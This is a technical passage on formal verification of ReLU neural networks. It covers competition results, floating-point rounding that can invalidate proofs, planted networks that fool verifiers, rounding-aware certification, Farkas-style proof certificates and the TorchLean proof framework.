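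A verifier can also save work by reusing results from earlier cases. NeuralSAT does this with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique borrowed from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of signs is impossible or safe, it records the part of the combination responsible and skips every later case that contains that part. The cutting planes that α,β-CROWN derives from finished cases serve the same purpose.

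### Results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual competition runs all the tools on rented machines of equal price. Each benchmark may take at most six hours. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit.

The 2025 scores below are for the 16 main benchmarks, so the maximum was 1,600. Ladner and colleagues list the 2026 places, which the organisers presented in Lisbon on 24 July.

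| Tool | Score in 2025 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1 | 1 |
| vibecheck | | | 2 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 4 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | | | 9 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 7 | 12 |
| Agate | | | 13 |

After the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on linear bounds and branch and bound, both running on graphics processors. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, fits this pattern. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and its own branch and bound. NeuralSAT dropped from second to fourth place, but both reports list the same version of its code.

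The lower-ranked tools give some idea of what splitting adds. SuperSimple never splits. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none settles the question. Its developer entered it as a baseline, but it beat four of the other twelve tools. Agate combines interval bounds with splitting the input box, like the five slabs in the running example. It came last, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

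In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum solved all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, taking at most 116 seconds per problem. One of the three, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor. On safeNLP, with its single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems within 20 seconds each.

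Verifiers still can't decide many properties of larger networks. On a benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN solved 153 of 180 problems, more than any other tool, but only 22 of those 153 results were proofs. On two much deeper CIFAR-100 classifiers, it proved 100 properties, refuted 29 and left 71 undecided.

NNV reported proofs for 190 of the same 200 CIFAR-100 problems and received the full 100 points for that benchmark. α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. NNV's entry included a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV received no penalty in the official scoring, but the organisers also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. Under that scoring, NNV had 19 incorrect results and α,β-CROWN scored the full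 1,600 points.

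## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

So far we have treated the running example as a function on real numbers, but the program that runs it and the verifier both compute with rounded numbers. Rounding makes no difference here, because the smallest margin, 0.5, is almost a million times larger than any rounding error that can occur. But a proved property can be false for the running program if the property holds only by a tiny margin, or if someone built the network to deceive a verifier.

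We need to distinguish the exact network, the verifier and the deployed program. The exact network is the mathematical function on real numbers. The verifier is a program that computes bounds on this function, and it rounds the results of its own additions and multiplications. The deployed program evaluates the network on a particular machine. It also rounds, often doing the arithmetic in a different order from the verifier and sometimes at a different precision.

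A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in single precision and 53 in double. The computer normally rounds the result of each operation to the nearest floating-point number. In single precision, this changes the result by at most a fraction 2⁻²⁴ (about 6·10⁻⁸) of its value.

Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In double precision, both give 1. The order in which a deployed network adds its terms depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes at once. With parallel processing, the order can also change from one run to the next.

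### How large does the margin have to be?

In the running example, the weights and the bias 2.5 are exact in single precision, so only the additions and the subtraction round. The value of z1 is at most 2 in size. Computing z2 takes two additions, and in any order the intermediate result is at most 3.5 in size and the final one at most 4.5. The total error in the margin is therefore at most about

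(2 + 3.5 + 4.5)·2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6·10⁻⁷.

Neither the ReLUs nor the comparison of the two scores adds rounding error, so the deployed network's margin is above 0.499999 at every single-precision input in the box. Even in half precision, which has 11 binary digits, the error would be about 0.005.

Now enlarge the box until the property only just holds. Let r = 1.25 − 2⁻²³, the largest single-precision number below 1.25. The exact minimum margin is 2.5 − 2r = 2⁻²², or about 2.4·10⁻⁷, so the property is true. At the input (1, −r) the exact pre-activations are

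z1 = 2.25 − 2⁻²³

z2 = 2.25 + 2⁻²³.

Single-precision numbers between 2 and 4 are 2⁻²² apart, so each of these values lies halfway between two of them. The standard rounding rule is to take the one whose last binary digit is 0, which is 2.25 in both cases. The program therefore computes equal scores, and gives the wrong answer if it breaks ties in favour of the first class.

### Rounding the verifier's bounds outward

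A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For example, the single-precision bounds on 2²⁴ + 1 are 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 2²⁴ gives the interval [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1. With this outward rounding, the verifier's bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic.

Outward rounding in the verifier doesn't in general account for how the deployed program's arithmetic differs from the exact network's or the verifier's. For example, a program that computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ in 32-bit floating point gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. A verifier that computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 never has to round, so it gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact sum but not the program's result.

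Many leading verifiers don't take even this precaution. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV as assuming real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation. PyRAT, another competition tool, does use rounded intervals.

### The first systematic failures

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a verifier's claims false in practice. They used MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on image classifiers trained to resist attacks. They ran the classifiers with five implementations of the same convolution, some on CPUs and some on GPUs.

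Their search relies on properties with tiny margins being easy to find. Suppose a continuous network robustly assigns some class to one input but doesn't assign it to every input. As we move the surrounding box from that input to one with a different class, the smallest margin over the box changes continuously from positive to negative, so somewhere it is positive but as small as we like.

Jia and Rinard dimmed a photograph until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They made random changes, too small to see, near the input with the lowest margin to search for an image that the running network would misclassify. They found such images for the implementations they tested, even though the verifier had reported that none existed. Each implementation made different rounding errors, so each needed its own search. For CROWN, they produced wrong results by changing the network itself.

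These were borderline cases that the researchers had to look for. They proposed modelling rounding in both the verifier and the network, or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

### Failures that someone has planted

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if every property it declares proved is true of the network computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if every such property is true of the deployed program. If the order of operations varies between runs, practical soundness requires a proved property to hold for every output the program could produce.

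They prove their results on about the simplest network possible, a neuron that adds up constants. Outward-rounded intervals always contain the exact sum. The lower end is also no higher than the lowest sum the deployed program can produce, provided the verifier adds in the order that produces that sum. But if the program may add in any order, then for some constants and some verifier order, the interval leaves out a sum the program can produce.

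Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the lowest sum. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard, as is a closely related problem. DeepPoly and CROWN have the same difficulty as interval methods because, on a sum of constants, they do the same calculation as interval arithmetic. Zonotope methods have it too, with slightly wider intervals.

To test real verifiers, researchers added small components to a classifier of handwritten digits. Each component changes the network's answers depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. With these additions, the classifier is 98.11 percent accurate on some systems and 0.11 percent on others. For one version, accuracy on the same graphics processor depended on whether it processed one image or ten at a time.

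In the table, "caught" means the verifier did not prove robustness for any of the first 100 test images. MN-BaB and GCP-CROWN use branch and bound, while RefinePoly and RefineZono add mixed-integer programming to DeepPoly and DeepZ.

| Verifiers | Different precision | Different order, easy | Different order, harder | Different order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
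| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the "harder" column to luck, for instance because some methods use wider intervals than they need.

The last column is open to dispute. The hardest version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried, so it counts against a verifier only if the verifier should cover every possible order. They argue that it should, because it is very hard to work out which orders a complex system might use. The attacks also require control over the network's weights, so they matter less to someone verifying their own network than to someone using a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network.

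The paper doesn't offer a practically sound verifier. Its authors expect such a verifier to need strong assumptions, like a fixed and known order of operations.

### Bounding the rounding error of the deployed program

Murray partly addresses this by bounding how much the deployed program can differ from the exact network. His method uses a Lipschitz constant L instead of propagating bounds through a box. The margin changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs, so if the margin at x is greater than L·ε, it is positive at every point within distance ε of x.

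In the running example, the margin changes at a rate of at most 2 where the first ReLU is active and at most √2 where it is inactive, so L = 2. The margin at the centre is 2.5, which proves the property at every point whose straight-line distance from the centre is less than 2.5/2 = 1.25. These points form a disc that doesn't include the corners of our box, which are about 1.41 from the centre.

A deployed program has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and subtracts the rounding errors separately:

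(computed margin at x) − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here E₁ bounds the error in the computed margin at x, and E₂ bounds the error at any other input within distance ε. We need E₁ to get from the computed margin at x to the exact one, and E₂ to get from the exact margin at the other input to the computed one. In the running example both errors are below 10⁻⁶, so the provable distance shrinks by less than 10⁻⁶.

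For larger networks, the method starts from a standard bound on rounding error. The error in a sum of n products is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, plus a tiny term for numbers very close to zero, where u is the relative rounding error of one operation (2⁻²⁴ in single precision). This bound holds for every order of addition. The method then tracks the errors from layer to layer, allowing for how much each weight matrix can amplify them, and checks that no number becomes too large for the floating-point format.

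To test whether all this is necessary, Murray attacked an earlier, formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶, and none at the radii people normally use. He then changed the weights so that very large numbers cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors in the deployed program. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but he refuted the certificates of 24, 204 and 370 ordinary test images on the three classifiers. The new certifier rejected all of these false certificates.

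The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the method certifies. The worst-case version uses only the error bounds above. The other version also runs the network in double precision and measures the difference between the single-precision and double-precision results. HIGGS contains particle-physics data, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

| Test set | Exact arithmetic | Single precision, worst case | Single precision, with measurements |
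|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes more from the inputs than from the network, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses only about one point. The rounding allowance grows with the size of the input, and the radius on CIFAR-10 is very small. The method loses nothing in double precision but certifies no inputs in half precision. Checking each input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-time calculation of up to about three minutes per network.

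The guarantee covers fully connected networks with activations that add no rounding error, such as ReLU. It requires standard rounding in a known precision, but the order of additions can be unknown. It doesn't cover operations that the hardware fuses or other hardware-specific code. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

He also describes DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point execution, although Szász and colleagues found that both missed planted behaviour. The difference in precision explains only some of these failures, because both also failed the hardest test on the order of operations. Both seem to be sound only if the deployed program adds in an order that the analysis covers. Even then, the rounding allowances can be too large to be useful. In its single-precision mode, a version of DeepPoly for graphics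 processors verified 90 percent of the MNIST images but at most 0.02 percent of the images in each of four other sets.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

Careful rounding doesn't protect against mistakes in the verifier's code, such as the wrong library assumption behind the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. To catch such mistakes, a verifier can produce a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can use to check the proof. We then don't have to trust the verifier, because a faulty certificate fails the check.

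The running example has a very short certificate. In the two cases of the split, the margin is

m = 0.5 + 2·(x2 + 1) if the first ReLU is active

m = 0.5 + (x1 + 1) + (x2 + 1) if it is inactive.

The box constraints x1 ≥ −1 and x2 ≥ −1 make every bracket nonnegative, so m is at least 0.5. A checker only has to multiply out the brackets, compare the results with 2·x2 + 2.5 and x1 + x2 + 2.5, and confirm that the multipliers 2, 1 and 1 are not negative. (Both formulas assume that the second ReLU is active. The second identity proves this too, because its right-hand side equals z2.)

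Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, builds verification on certificates of this kind. Collect the constraints of one case, including the negated property, into a system Av ≤ b, where v contains all the variables. A Farkas certificate is a list of multipliers y with

y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

If we multiply each constraint by its multiplier and add them up, all the variables cancel, leaving the false inequality that 0 is at most some negative number. So no point can satisfy all the constraints, and this case contains no counterexample.

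In the active case of the running example, the constraints we need are 2·x2 ≤ −2.5, which is the negated property, and −x2 ≤ 1, from the box. With multipliers 1 and 2 they add up to

0 ≤ −2.5 + 2 = −0.5.

In the inactive case, adding x1 + x2 ≤ −2.5, −x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1, each with multiplier 1, gives the same contradiction. The multipliers of the box constraints are the same as in the two identities above.

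Farkas's lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of this kind has no solution. If the constraints contain only rational numbers, the multipliers can be rational too, so the checker can use exact arithmetic. Gokavarapu proves that with d variables, at most d + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero.

A similar certificate can prove an inequality instead of a contradiction. If y ≥ 0, yᵀA = cᵀ and yᵀb ≤ τ, then every solution v of Av ≤ b satisfies c·v ≤ τ. For example, multiplying two constraints in the mixed-integer encoding of the first ReLU by one half and adding them gives the triangle's upper line. A verifier can therefore certify its intermediate bounds as well as its final answer.

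A solver that uses floating-point arithmetic may return 1.9999999 instead of 2, and then the variables don't quite cancel. Every input has a lower and an upper bound, so we can repair the certificate by adding a small multiple of one of these constraints and checking that the total is still negative. This works as long as the original total isn't too close to zero.

Certificates for long proofs can be very large, because each finished case needs its own certificate and there may be millions of cases. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole box. Such a certificate applies only to the exact network, so we still have to subtract a rounding allowance before the result applies to the deployed program.

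### What TorchLean proves and what it trusts

Lean is a proof assistant. People write definitions and proofs in it, and a small core called the kernel checks every step. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) use Lean to define neural networks, run them and prove properties about them in one place, so that all three steps refer to the same network. Normally, a verifier reads a file exported from the training software. An error in the export can change the network slightly, and a correct proof may then be about the wrong function.

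TorchLean represents a network as a graph of basic operations and defines what each operation computes. The same graph can run on exact real numbers, on a detailed model of single-precision arithmetic or on intervals. George and colleagues prove in Lean that interval bounds are sound for the supported operations. If an operation's input intervals contain the true inputs, its output interval contains the true output. Applying this to each operation in turn gives sound bounds for the whole network. They also prove that each basic operation in their single-precision model equals the exact operation followed by rounding, as long as no result overflows or is undefined.

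Outside programs such as α-CROWN can supply tighter bounds as certificates. TorchLean recomputes each neuron's bounds from those of earlier neurons and rejects any claim that its own calculation doesn't support. If the proof splits the input box, TorchLean checks that the pieces cover the box and that the property holds on each piece.

TorchLean's robustness theorem compares separate bounds on the scores, so it can't prove the running example robust on the whole box. TorchLean can also bound the margin directly by back-substitution, which would prove robustness if we split the box at x2 = −0.5. The proof that splits on the sign of z1 doesn't fit TorchLean's certificate format as easily, because TorchLean accepts a ReLU as active or inactive only if the neuron's interval lies on one side of zero, and the interval for z1 is [−2, 2].

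George and colleagues tried several methods on 30 problems about digit classifiers:

| Method | Properties proved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds in Lean | 0 | 6.05 |
| CROWN in Lean | 6 | 22.60 |
| CROWN in Lean with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, graphics processor | 13 | 7.67 |

The 13 results from the graphics processor count as TorchLean proofs only after Lean has checked the exported bounds. Even the results in the first three rows rely on unproved steps. A Python program translates the network and the property into TorchLean's format. For speed, the checker also used ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot inspect.

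TorchLean's own single-precision model does not rely on the machine's arithmetic, but it is far slower. In one stage of a test on a neural controller, the Python version took about 0.015 seconds and the version using this model took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long.

TorchLean also doesn't prove that the code on a graphics processor computes what the Lean definitions specify. To apply a theorem to a particular machine, the user must assume that the machine's arithmetic matches the formal model, including rounding and the order of additions. George and colleagues state this assumption and leave proving it for real hardware to future work.
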